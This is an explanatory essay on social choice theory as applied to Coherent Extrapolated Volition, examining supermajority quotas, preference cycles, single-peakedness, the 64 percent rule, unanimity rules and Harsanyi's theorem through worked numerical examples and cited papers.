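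Perhaps the AI could set a different threshold for each pair of options, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's suggestion that a large intervention should need more agreement than a small one. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak 1982) shows that this approach has limits. The paper covers every rule that never produces a cycle and meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. If there are more options than people, at least one person can veto some of the pairs, and the share of pairs that this person can veto approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows. If the rule also treats everyone alike, everyone can veto the same pairs, so with many options nearly every verdict needs unanimity, however the designers vary the thresholds.

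### Options that differ by degree

Some choices are about amounts, such as how much of the Earth to leave wild or how much to spend on medicine, and so have infinitely many options. When these options form a bounded space with no gaps or dents, Greenberg's main theorem gives a much lower quota than the unanimity that the formula for a finite list would seem to require. If the space has *d* dimensions, a quota of more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the people guarantees an unbeaten option, and no lower quota does. The quota is more than half for one dimension, more than two thirds for two, and more than ten elevenths for ten.

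The theorem assumes that people's preferences are continuous, which means that a tiny change in an option never causes a sudden change in how much someone likes it. It also assumes that preferences are convex, which means that anyone who likes two options at least as much as a third also likes every blend of the two at least as much as the third. Convexity is plausible for budgets, since someone who would accept either of two spending plans will usually accept a compromise between them. It is much less plausible for whole ways of life. A person could be content for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right, but horrified by a mixture of the two.

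The guarantee is also weaker than the one for a finite list, because an unbeaten option can exist while other options form a cycle. In two dimensions, for example, the options could fill a polygon with 100 corners. People with convex preferences can rank the corners in any order, including the rotated rankings from before, so the corners can form a cycle in which each verdict has 99 supporters out of 100. With a quota of 67, the polygon still contains an unbeaten option. An AI that searches the whole space can find that option and stop, but one that keeps moving to whichever corner beats the present one will cycle among the corners indefinitely.

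Greenberg's theorem helps CEV less as the number of dimensions on which futures differ grows. For a group of 100 people, 99 dimensions already require unanimity. For eight billion people, 99 dimensions don't require unanimity, but the threshold must still be more than 99 percent to guarantee that an unbeaten future exists.

### Verdicts that do not chain

In the running example, a quota of 70 removed the cycle but left verdicts that were not transitive. Transitivity can also fail at a quota high enough to rule out cycles for every profile. Suppose 52 people rank the three decent futures XYZ, 24 rank them YZX and 24 rank them ZXY. The quota is 76, which is higher than needed to rule out cycles among three options.

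| Comparison | Supporters | Verdict at a quota of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 52 + 24 = 76 | yes |
| Y over Z | 52 + 24 = 76 | yes |
| X over Z | 52 | no |
| Z over X | 24 + 24 = 48 | no |

If people are living in Z, it is unclear what the AI should do, because the outcome depends on whether Y is on its list of options. If it compares Z directly with X, it finds a split of 52 to 48 and falls back on its default. If it considers Y first, 76 people support moving there, and once people are in Y, 76 support moving on to X.

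The middle step matters because the two groups of 76 don't fully overlap. At most 24 people oppose each verdict, so at least 52 support both, and only those 52 are certain to prefer X to Z. Each further verdict in a chain can lose another 24. As few as 28 people may prefer the end of the chain to its beginning after three verdicts, as few as 4 after four, and possibly nobody after five. At lower quotas, it can take fewer verdicts to reach zero. With a quota of 61 in the running example, an AI that starts in Z moves to Y and then to X, although 60 of the 100 people prefer Z to X.

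A supermajority rule inevitably leaves some splits, such as 52 to 48, unresolved. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, compare three properties people might want in a rule for choosing between two options: a minority can block a decision, the rule holds both options to the same standard, and one option wins whenever the votes are unequal. They show that no such rule can have all three. If an AI implementing CEV stays in Z by default, it therefore gives Z an advantage over X that Z's 48 supporters could not have secured under an even-handed rule.

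Xefteris (2011), in *Consistency in (Super-)Majority Decision*, identified which profiles of three options avoid broken chains when the number of people is odd and the rule counts missing verdicts as ties. The condition applies after removing pairs of people whose rankings are exact opposites, which doesn't change the margin on any comparison. Among the people who remain, either one option must come first or last often enough to settle both of its comparisons, or there must be no verdicts at all. Every other profile leaves a gap or a cycle. This condition is demanding, though CEV does not have to count missing verdicts as ties.

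### Ten changes, each with 90 percent support

At a quota of 90, each verdict in a chain can lose ten people, so a chain of ten can lose everyone. Suppose the 100 people live in ten towns of ten, and every town has a wood that its residents love. Felling a town's wood gives everybody in the other nine towns some cheap timber. Each person likes the timber, but nine loads of it don't make up for losing their own wood. On each person's own scale, let a load of timber be worth 1 point and the loss of their wood cost 10. (Only the order of the totals matters, so nobody has to compare one person's points with another's.)

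The AI considers one felling at a time and compares it with the present state of things:

| Woods felled so far | Town 1 resident | Town 5 resident | Town 10 resident | People who supported the latest felling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 5 | −6 | −6 | 5 | 90 |
| 9 | −2 | −2 | 9 | 90 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 90 |

The AI has 90 percent agreement for each felling, from a different 90 people each time. After the tenth, nobody has a wood, everybody is at −1, and all 100 people prefer the state they started from.

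The eleven states form a cycle because 90 people support each of the ten fellings and all 100 support going back to the start. A quota of 91 rules out cycles among eleven options and would have saved all the woods. But if there are twenty towns of five people and a wood is worth 20 points, every felling has 95 supporters, so the "95% majority" that Yudkowsky mentioned in passing would not protect people either. For any quota short of unanimity, the same result occurs if the population is divided into small enough groups.

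One remedy is to compare every proposal with the original state instead of the present one. The first felling still passes, 90 to 10. The second now fails, because the residents of Towns 1 and 2 prefer the original state and only 80 people support the proposal. This limits the damage, but Town 1 still loses its wood simply because it came first on the list. The AI could also ask about all ten fellings as a single package, which nobody would support. That works only if it knows the full list in advance and recognises that the fellings belong together.

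Majority rule does much worse. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary in several dimensions, a series of majority-backed steps can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem also covers other rules under which, whenever a group is too small to win, the people outside it can win. A quota of 90 out of 100 is not such a rule, because if people split evenly, neither half can win. The theorem therefore does not show that 90 percent agreement could lead an AI to almost any option, and the woods example shows only that it can lead to one that everyone regrets.

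Economists have tried to repair cycles and broken chains by adding the rankings that the verdicts imply. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, the AI could also rank X over Z, and treat options in a cycle as tied. In the example of the woods, this makes the original state and the treeless one equally good, although everyone prefers the original. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, notes this defect and proposes using every quota at once. Low quotas fill in as much of the ranking as possible, and verdicts that still hold at high quotas break the ties that cycles create at low quotas. The method never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers to it.

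In the running example, Okumura's method ranks the futures X, Y, Z, W. The verdicts for X over Y and Y over Z hold up to a quota of 70, but the verdict for Z over X holds only up to 60, so the method breaks the cycle by dropping that verdict, the weakest of the three. The ranking is complete, and nobody has to choose a quota. The method gives up independence, as any such method must, and it puts X first even though 60 people prefer Z to X. That may be the best available choice for a committee that has to pick something, but it would be hard to describe as acting where people's wishes cohere.

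### Quotas for connected yes-or-no questions

The AI could ask which statements people would accept on reflection, instead of ranking whole futures. Three such statements might be that it should end ageing, that people should be free to have as many children as they like, and that the population should never exceed some fixed number. If everyone knows that any two of these can hold together but all three cannot, a consistent person rejects at least one. If a different third of humanity rejects each statement, each has the support of two thirds, and an AI with a two-thirds quota accepts all three.

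Dietrich and List's general result has the same form as this counting argument. It concerns sets of statements that are inconsistent together but become consistent if we remove any one of them. If the largest such set contains *z* statements, a single quota for all statements avoids contradictions for every profile if and only if it is more than (*z* − 1)/*z* of the people. A cycle is a special case, because "X is better than Y", "Y is better than Z" and "Z is better than X" form such a set.

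This result is in one way more encouraging for CEV than the one about futures, because the quota depends on how the questions are connected, not on how many there are. If the AI asks a thousand questions whose answers never constrain one another, the only possible contradiction is between a statement and its denial, and a bare majority is enough to prevent it. But shared resources soon connect the questions. Suppose people would want ten projects and there are means to carry out any nine. The ten statements in favour of the projects and the statement that the AI must stay within its means cannot all be true together, though any ten of these eleven can, so the safe quota is more than ten elevenths.

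Dietrich and List also allow a separate quota for each statement. In a set of three, the quotas for 100 people must add up to more than 200. Three quotas of 67 meet this condition, and so do 51, 75 and 75. The AI could therefore accept the limit on population with 51 supporters while requiring 75 for each of the other two. (The quotas for each statement and its denial must also add up to more than 100.) This makes precise one part of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, that an AI should need less agreement to hold back than to act. But making it easier to accept one statement always makes it harder to accept a statement that conflicts with it.

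As with rankings, avoiding contradictions does not ensure that the AI accepts what follows from its other conclusions. Suppose 34 people reject the population limit, 33 reject unlimited children and 33 reject an end to ageing. At a quota of 67, the AI accepts that it should end ageing and that people should be free to have as many children as they like, each with exactly 67 supporters. Together these imply that there can be no fixed limit on population, which only 34 people accept.

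The AI might take the questions one at a time and treat earlier answers as binding. Dietrich and List show how badly this can go under majority rule. In their example, three ministers consider whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether to accept the principle that action is right exactly when the country has the weapons. Two deny that it has the weapons, two accept the principle and two favour action. If the ministers settle the facts and the principle first, they conclude that they should not act. If they settle the action and the principle first, they conclude that the country has the weapons, so their wish to act determines what they officially believe.

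A quota above the safe level prevents reversals of this kind, but the order of the questions can still determine whether the AI reaches a conclusion. In the ageing example, an AI that first settles the questions about ageing and children infers that there can be no population limit. If it asks about the limit first, it finds too little support for either answer and leaves the question open. When three or more statements are connected in this way, only a unanimity requirement makes the order irrelevant.

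## When is a lower supermajority safe?

The safe quotas so far are high because they must work for every possible profile, including the rotated rankings. A designer willing to assume something about people's wishes can often use a lower quota.

The oldest such assumption is that the options lie along a line. Suppose people are deciding how much of the Earth's land to leave wild. One person might think 30 percent is ideal and like other shares less the further they are from 30 in either direction. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone's have this shape on the same line, even if their peaks differ.

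The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a majority is then enough. If the median person, the one in the middle when people are ordered by their ideals, wants 40 percent, then at least half of the people want 40 percent or less, and they all prefer 40 to anything higher. Likewise, at least half want 40 percent or more, and they all prefer 40 to anything lower. So no majority can prefer another figure to 40 percent.

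Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles, as *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998) proves. If more than half prefer X to Y and more than half prefer Y to Z, at least one person is in both majorities and ranks the three XYZ. In a cycle, more than half also prefer Z to X, so by the same reasoning someone ranks them YZX and someone ranks them ZXY. Each option is then last for someone. But when preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, so there can be no such cycle. (Ties can still break a chain if people split exactly in half.) In the running example, X, Y and Z each come last among the decent futures for at least 30 people, so no way of ordering them along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

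The options don't have to form a line to prevent a cycle, as long as one of the three rotated rankings is missing. Dasgupta and Maskin mention French presidential elections in which voters either admired or detested Jean-Marie Le Pen, so nobody ranked him between the Gaullist and the Socialist.

When the options lie on a line, verdicts are transitive at any quota above half. Suppose X reaches the quota against Y, and Y reaches it against Z. If Y lies between X and Z, everyone who prefers X to Y also prefers X to Z. If X lies between Y and Z, everyone who prefers Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In both cases X reaches the quota against Z. Z can't lie between X and Y, because everyone who prefers Y to Z would then prefer Y to X. They are more than half of the group, so X could not have reached the quota against Y.

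Real preferences rarely fit a line perfectly, and under majority rule even a few exceptions can create a cycle. If 49 people rank the options XYZ, 49 rank them YZX and 2 rank them ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although 98 of the 100 rankings fit the same line. A supermajority rule tolerates more exceptions. At a quota of 64 in 100, the same cycle requires at least 64 people to hold each of those three preferences. Any two groups of 64 share at least 28 members, so at least 28 people must hold each of the three rankings.

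### How often do cycles occur?

One way to estimate this is to draw profiles at random. *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules* (Balasko and Crès, 1997) describes a population by the share of people who hold each possible ranking, and treats every possible list of shares as equally likely. With *m* options there are *m*! rankings, which is 6 for three options and 720 for six. If the quota is a fraction *q* of the people, the probability of a cycle is at most *m*! × ((1 − *q*)/0.4714)^(*m*!). This bound shrinks very fast once *q* is above about 53 percent, and Balasko and Crès conclude that cycles become rare above that level.

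That conclusion depends on having many options. At a quota of 54 percent, the bound is about 1.6 in 100,000 for six options, but for three, four or five it is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. MacIver simulated some of these cases. About 6 percent of random profiles with three options have a majority cycle, and about a quarter of those still have one at 54 percent. Reducing the share of profiles with a cycle to below one in a thousand requires a quota of about 59 percent for three options and 57 percent for four.

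The result is also less useful than it looks. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, showed that in this model cycles become rare at any quota above half as the number of options grows, but only because decisions become rare too. With seven options there are 5,040 rankings, and their random shares average out so that most comparisons end within one percentage point of an even split. A quota of 53 percent is then hardly ever met, so it produces few contradictions but also few decisions. A bare majority does produce decisions, but the probability of a cycle approaches certainty as options are added.

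Cycles are rare in surveys of real electorates. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analysed surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options. One option beat all the others in all 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential ones. The exception was Peru in 2011, where a cycle left no such winner, but the cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Counting cycles anywhere in the rankings, they found only 5 among 8,099 sets of three options.

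These voters' preferences were only roughly single-peaked. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 80 percent of respondents ranked three leading parties in an order that fitted the left–right line, and fewer than 20 percent put the middle party, D66, last. Respondents very narrowly preferred D66 to the conservative VVD, by 342 to 327, and the VVD to the green GroenLinks, by 376 to 368. Even so, only about 5 percent ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, and a cycle would have needed many more people to do so.

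This is good evidence that majority cycles are rare when people choose among a handful of established parties, but weaker evidence about an AI that can invent unlimited futures, because parties compete for the same voters along familiar political divisions. The Dutch figures also show that a group can have no cycles and still agree on very little, since none of those verdicts would meet a quota of 64.

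### Does deliberation help?

CEV starts from the wishes people would have after reflection, so it matters whether thinking and talking make preferences more single-peaked. Deliberative Polls partly test this by having a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, and answer again.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2013) compared participants' rankings before and after deliberative events. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common line tended to rise, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase. Deliberation seems to have helped people agree on what the dispute was about,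 which is enough to prevent a cycle but would not help an AI reach a high quota.

However, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. An extrapolation that removed this bias would avoid the problem, but one that let people talk without removing it might not. A few days of discussion are also far less than the decades of growth that Yudkowsky had in mind.

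### The 64 percent rule

A single dimension is rarely enough to describe what people disagree about. Barbaro and Kurella found that ratings needed three underlying dimensions in 49 percent of elections and two in another 34 percent. Black's guarantee no longer holds once there are two or more. Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, proved that if 22 people's ideals are scattered at random over a plane, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, the chance that some option cannot be defeated by a majority vote is below 1 percent. That chance falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

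Greenberg's quota ensures that some option is unbeaten, but it rises towards unanimity as dimensions are added. Caplin and Nalebuff's *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), which extends their 1988 paper, gives conditions under which 64 percent is enough in any number of dimensions.

In the simplest version, every option is a point in a space, and each person prefers points nearer their ideal. The ideals fill a region with no holes or dents. Their density is concave, so it forms a single hill along any straight line through the region. The 1991 version also covers bell-shaped densities. With eight billion people, a smooth distribution is a reasonable approximation of the population.

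The mean person's ideal is the average of everybody's ideals. A challenger to it wins the people whose ideals are closer to the challenger, and those ideals all lie beyond a boundary halfway between the two points. Sliding that boundary back until it passes through the mean can only add people to the challenger's side. So no challenger can win more people than there are on the larger side of a straight cut through the mean.

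If ideals are spread evenly, a cut through the centre of mass can divide them most unequally in two dimensions when they fill a triangle. The triangle's centre of mass is two thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side, so a cut parallel to that side leaves a smaller triangle at the corner with two thirds of the height and width. This has 4/9 of the area, so the other part has 5/9, or 55.6 percent. In three dimensions, the most unequal division occurs with a cone. Its centre of mass is three quarters of the way from the tip to the base, so a cut parallel to the base leaves the larger part with 1 − (3/4)³ of the volume, or 57.8 percent.

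In *d* dimensions the larger part is at most 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*. As *d* grows, (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d* falls towards 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so the bound rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent. Crès and Tvede's *Production in Incomplete Markets* gives the general formula, which also covers uneven spreads. If the density of ideals over a flat region is concave, the space under its graph is a solid with one more dimension than the region, so the bound is the same as for an even spread with one more dimension.

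| Dimensions | Most who can oppose the mean person's ideal, even spread | Same, concave hill | Greenberg's quota, any spread: more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 57.8% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.0% | 75% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 61.6% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |

Caplin and Nalebuff showed in 1991 that one option is unbeatable. In Greenberg's setting, there could still be cycles among the other options, but here the same argument rules those out too. If 64 percent prefer X to Y, the mean person must agree with them, because no group that leaves out the mean can be that large. The mean person therefore agrees with every verdict. Since their ranking is transitive, the verdicts can't form a cycle, however many options there are.

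A chain of verdicts can still end at an outcome that too few people prefer to the starting point, but the shortfall is much smaller than in the example of the ten woods, where nobody preferred the outcome. Every step brings the AI closer to the mean person's ideal, so however many steps it takes, at least 36 percent of people prefer where it ends to where it started.

### Three clusters

The safety of a lower supermajority depends on enough people having ideals near the middle of the population. If a third of the people have their ideal at each corner of a triangle with sides of length 1, the mean ideal is at the centre, 0.58 from each corner, but nobody holds it. The midpoint of any side is only 0.50 from two of the corners, so two thirds of the people prefer it to the centre.

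No other option does better. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes Greenberg's argument for this. For any option inside the triangle, two clusters both prefer some point on the side that joins them. For any option outside it, everybody prefers the nearest point of the triangle. So with a quota of 64 percent, every option loses to some other option, and an AI that keeps looking for improvements never stops.

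The rankings in the running example fit this picture exactly. Place X, Y and Z on the three sides, each a third of the way along from a different corner, and the distances are:

| Cluster | To X | To Y | To Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 | XYZ |
| B | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.67 | YZX |
| C | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.33 | ZXY |

With equal clusters, two thirds of the people support each verdict in the cycle. With the original groups of 40, 30 and 30, B and C together have only 60 people and can't reach 64. Every winning group must then include A, and A's ideal is the only unbeaten option in the whole triangle. This removes the cycle, but it gives the 40 people in A exactly what they want.

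With three clusters, a 64 percent rule fails only narrowly. A quota just above two thirds would fix this, and so would a few moderates. If 5 people in 100 had their ideal at the exact centre, any two clusters would together hold just over 63 percent and could not overturn the centre. The rule falls further short with more clusters. With four equal clusters at the corners of a pyramid, 75 percent can unite against any option, and with ten clusters in nine dimensions, 90 percent can. In the ten-cluster case, 29 people in 100 would have to be at the centre to make 64 percent safe. The ten towns with their woods were much like these ten clusters.

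Crès and Ünver doubt that politics ever reaches Greenberg's worst case. Ideology ties issues together, so a person's view on defence spending helps predict their view on kindergartens. In the United States Congress, two dimensions account for more than 80 percent of the variation in votes in nearly every period. Crès and Ünver show that if such links are random, they almost always turn that worst case into a nearly symmetric one as the number of issues grows. No alternative can then beat the mean person's ideal, even under bare majority rule.

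### Would extrapolated wishes fit?

That argument may not carry over to people who know more. Crès and Ünver quote the political scientist Samuel Popkin, who saw ideology as a mark of uncertainty and of an inability to connect policies with benefits. If so, better-informed people would need it less and might judge each issue separately. Their views would then vary along the many dimensions that ideology had combined.

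Tovey's 1991 work raises a similar worry. He found that majority rule becomes stable in large, suitably centred populations if people ignore improvements below some small size, for instance because they can't perceive them. He remarks that individual limitations may contribute to social stability, but extrapolation is supposed to remove many of those limitations. The programmers could restore a threshold below which improvements are ignored, but they would have to decide how large it should be for each person.

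Under the 64 percent rule, the number of dimensions matters less than how people's views are distributed, and reflection could make that distribution more or less favorable. Hostile groups might find that they share more than they thought and fill the space between them. But some of the people now in the middle may be undecided, misinformed or inconsistent. If reflection led each of them to the view that best fits their deepest values, it could make them more coherent individually but the group less so, by emptying the middle and leaving a few tight clusters, one for each set of values that survives scrutiny. Nobody has evidence on which would happen.

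The simple version of the theorem, like Greenberg's, assumes that people like compromises, which is doubtful for whole ways of life.

The 64 percent rule protects against cycles only if the population and what it wants stay fixed while the AI compares the options. Crès and Tvede study shareholders who vote on a company's plans. If shareholders expect a new plan to win, those who dislike it sell shares to those who like it, so the plan gains votes because people expected it to win. In one of their examples, this creates a cycle between two plans even at quotas very close to unanimity. An AI that reshapes the world could face a similar problem if it updates its estimates as it goes, because each future would produce different people with different wishes.

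An AI with a full set of extrapolated wishes would not have to assume how they are distributed. It could calculate, for each option, the largest share of people who would prefer any single alternative, and then find the option for which that share is smallest. A quota of 64 percent would leave that option unbeaten if the share were 58 percent, but would be too low if it were 75 percent. However, designers who used this result to set the threshold would be doing so after seeing the wishes, when they could also work out which futures each threshold would allow.

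## What does unanimity settle, and what does it leave open?

Every lower quota discussed so far needs a limit on either the number of options or how people's wishes differ, but unanimity needs neither. The Pareto rule ranks X over Y only when every person prefers X to Y.

In this weak form, the rule gives no verdict if even one person has no preference between X and Y. Suppose ten people in 100 want a bridge in their village repaired and the other ninety don't care. The weak rule gives no verdict. The strong Pareto rule ranks X over Y when at least one person prefers X and nobody prefers Y, so it favours the repair. The strong version is more useful for CEV because, among eight billion people, somebody will be indifferent to almost anything. The two versions agree in the running example because nobody in it ranks two futures as tied.

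Unanimity requires more agreement than any other threshold, so it is the weakest criterion, in that accepting its verdicts commits a designer to the least. If all 100 people prefer X to W, the verdict also holds at every lower quota, such as 51 or 76. The Borda count also ranks X above W, since each person gives X more points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Arrow's theorem reports that he thought the unanimity principle "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Critics of the principle object that it can conflict with individual rights, as Sen showed in 1970, and that people sometimes agree only because their beliefs conflict. Plurality rule, which counts only first choices, can violate the principle. If we add V, the flawed copy of X, to the running example, neither V nor W is anyone's first choice, so plurality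 rule ties them although all 100 people prefer V to W.

Unanimous preferences are always transitive. If everyone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then each person's own ranking puts X above Z, so that preference is unanimous too. With a quota of 76 out of 100, each step in a chain can lose 24 supporters, but under unanimity no step loses any, however long the chain is. Unanimous preferences also can't form a cycle, because everyone would then have to prefer X to itself. This holds for any number of options, whether four futures or infinitely many.

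An AI that moves only when everyone prefers the next future can therefore never return to one it has left. With a finite list of options, it must eventually stop at an undominated option that everyone prefers to the starting point. In the example of the ten towns, it would not cut down any woods, because ten people object to the first felling.

Under a unanimity rule, where the AI stops can depend on its first move. Suppose 100 people live in W and all of them prefer X, Y and Z to it. The AI then has unanimous support for moving to any of the three. After it moves, at least 30 people oppose each further change, so it stays there. Unanimity supports leaving W but doesn't determine the destination. Somebody has to choose that on other grounds, and the Pareto rule then prevents those who would have preferred a different destination from changing it.

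### Why everyone ends up with a veto

Unanimity is the only quota whose verdicts are transitive for every profile, but instead of using a quota, a procedure could give some people more weight or treat different pairs of options differently. Such a procedure might reach more verdicts than unanimity does and still keep them transitive.

Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (1984) keeps Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, and requires collective rankings to be transitive but allows them to be incomplete. It shows that every procedure that meets these conditions has a group whose members each hold a veto. If all of them prefer X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y, whatever anybody else wants. If two of them disagree about X and Y, the collective ranking doesn't rank either option against the other.

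The proof starts, like Livson and Prokopenko's proof of Arrow's theorem, with the smallest group that always wins. Suppose that some of its members, A, prefer X to Y, and the rest, B, prefer Y to X. Give people these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Z | Y |
| B | Y | X | Z |
| Everyone outside the group | Z | X or Y | Y or X |

A and B together always win, and they all prefer X to Z, so the procedure ranks X over Z. If it also ranked Y over X, then by transitivity it would rank Y over Z. But only B prefers Y to Z, so B would have prevailed against everybody else. Weymark proves that a group that can do this on one pair can win on every pair, so B would be a winning group smaller than the smallest one. A tie between X and Y leads to the same contradiction, because Y would still rank over Z by transitivity.

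So A can block a verdict for Y over X, even if A is one person. By the same reasoning, B can block a verdict for X over Y, so the pair stays unranked. Independence extends the result to every profile in which A and B disagree this way, wherever people rank Z.

Two different groups can't both hold this power. One of them would contain somebody outside the other, and that person could veto a verdict the other group was supposed to guarantee. If the procedure treats everyone alike, the group must be the whole population, because if one group of 76 held this power, every other group of 76 would too. If we also strengthen weak Pareto to the strong version, the strong Pareto rule is the only procedure left.

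Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and reaching verdicts. If the people with vetoes rank options at random, one person gives a verdict on every pair, two people agree on half of the pairs, and ten agree on about one pair in 500. A designer could get a fairly full ranking by giving vetoes to a small council, but the ranking would reflect only the council's wishes.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had found a closely related result in 1969, though his paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), stayed unpublished for more than four decades. He required a verdict or a tie on every pair of options, and he relaxed transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, but ties need not carry over in the same way. Again there must be a group whose members each hold a veto, and this time their disagreements produce ties. Gibbard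 called this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the rule that let one member stop the business of the old Polish parliament. He thought it a terrible way to govern a large group, because it is undemocratic if only a few people have vetoes, and if everyone has one, decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Such paralysis matters less for CEV, which already leaves disputed matters alone.

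Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, find it unsatisfactory that a single dissenter can turn complete agreement into no verdict at all. Under their proportional rule, a verdict holds to a degree, roughly the share of people who support it, so one dissenter can keep the degree below 100 percent but can't reduce it to zero. They show that vetoes can be this weak only if X can rank above Y to some degree, and Y above Z to some degree, without X ranking above Z to any degree. For example, half the people might prefer X to Y and the other half Y to Z, while nobody prefers X to Z. An AI would also need to know what degree is high enough to act on, so its designers would still have to choose a coherence threshold.

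### Reading "no verdict" as "indifferent"

Only one rule, which Sen called the Pareto-extension rule, satisfies Gibbard's conditions, treats everyone alike and meets the strong Pareto condition. It agrees with the strong Pareto rule wherever that rule ranks a pair of options, and it treats every other pair as tied.

| Required of the collective ranking | Who has power under Arrow's other conditions | When members of the veto group disagree | With equal treatment and strong Pareto |
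|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | a dictator | – | no procedure |
| Complete, but ties need not chain | a group with vetoes | tie | Pareto-extension rule |
| Transitive, but gaps allowed | a group with vetoes | no verdict | strong Pareto rule |

The two rules look almost the same, and a programmer could easily build the wrong one by storing "equal" whenever there is no unanimous preference. Duddy and Piggins show the difference with an example in which one person ranks three options XYZ, another YXZ, and a third XZY. All three prefer X to Z, but they disagree about X and Y and about Y and Z. The Pareto-extension rule therefore ranks X over Z but ties X with Y, and Y with Z.

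Suppose people are living in X, and Y would use slightly less electricity. An AI that treats X and Y as equally good will switch to Y to save the electricity. If Z would use slightly less again, the AI will switch to Z. Everyone now prefers X, where they started, even though the AI considered each change harmless.

Weymark points out that if no individual ranks two options as tied, both rules leave the same options undominated. Confusing the rules is then harmless for an AI that looks through the whole list once and picks an undominated option. It causes trouble when the AI acts in steps and compares each new option only with the present one. The AI could avoid this by also comparing each new option with every option it has already passed up. In the three-person example, it would then reject Z because everyone prefers X.

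### How much is left open

The running example has six pairs of futures, and unanimity settles three of them. W loses in all three, so the AI learns that it should not turn everything into paperclips, but it learns nothing about how to rank X, Y and Z against each other. If even one person ranked W first, unanimity would settle none of the six pairs.

Larger groups usually leave more open. Suppose two people rank 1,000 options at random. The first person's favourite is undominated. The option that they put tenth is undominated only if the second person ranks it above all nine of the options ahead of it, which has a chance of one in ten. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/1,000 gives an average of about 7.5 undominated options. The number rises quickly with more people:

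| People ranking at random | Average number of undominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | more than 999 |

If 20 people rank 1,000 options independently and at random, the chance that all of them prefer one particular option to another is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. There are 999,000 ways to choose a first and a second option from the list, so on average there is slightly less than one unanimous preference, and unanimity rules out fewer than one of the 1,000 options. Among eight billion people, unanimous preferences would be far rarer.

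Random rankings exaggerate disagreement because people share many needs. How often real people come close to unanimity is an empirical question. The share of undominated options also depends on which options are listed. If a programmer added a thousand futures that nobody wants, unanimity would rule out nearly everything on the list without narrowing the choice among X, Y and Z.

### Harsanyi's theorem

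So far the options have been futures that the AI could bring about for certain. In practice, any plan could lead to various futures, each with some probability, so the AI must also rank gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that unanimity has much stronger consequences when the options include gambles.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the result with very little mathematics. If each person's ranking of gambles and the AI's ranking all fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and the AI respects unanimity about gambles, then the AI must rank all gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Respecting unanimity means that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the AI ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the AI ranks it higher.

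Their example has two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each person's utility is 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann would be equally happy with an apple or a 60 percent chance of a banana (and otherwise a coconut), so her utility for an apple is 0.6. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the AI's scale, giving both people bananas is worth 1 and giving both coconuts is worth 0. The AI assigns a value of *w* to giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* to the reverse. The problem is to find the AI's value for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

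In the first case, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between this and a 60 percent chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. Both are indifferent, so the AI must be too, which makes the outcome worth 0.6*w*. By the same argument, giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry is worth 0.5*v*.

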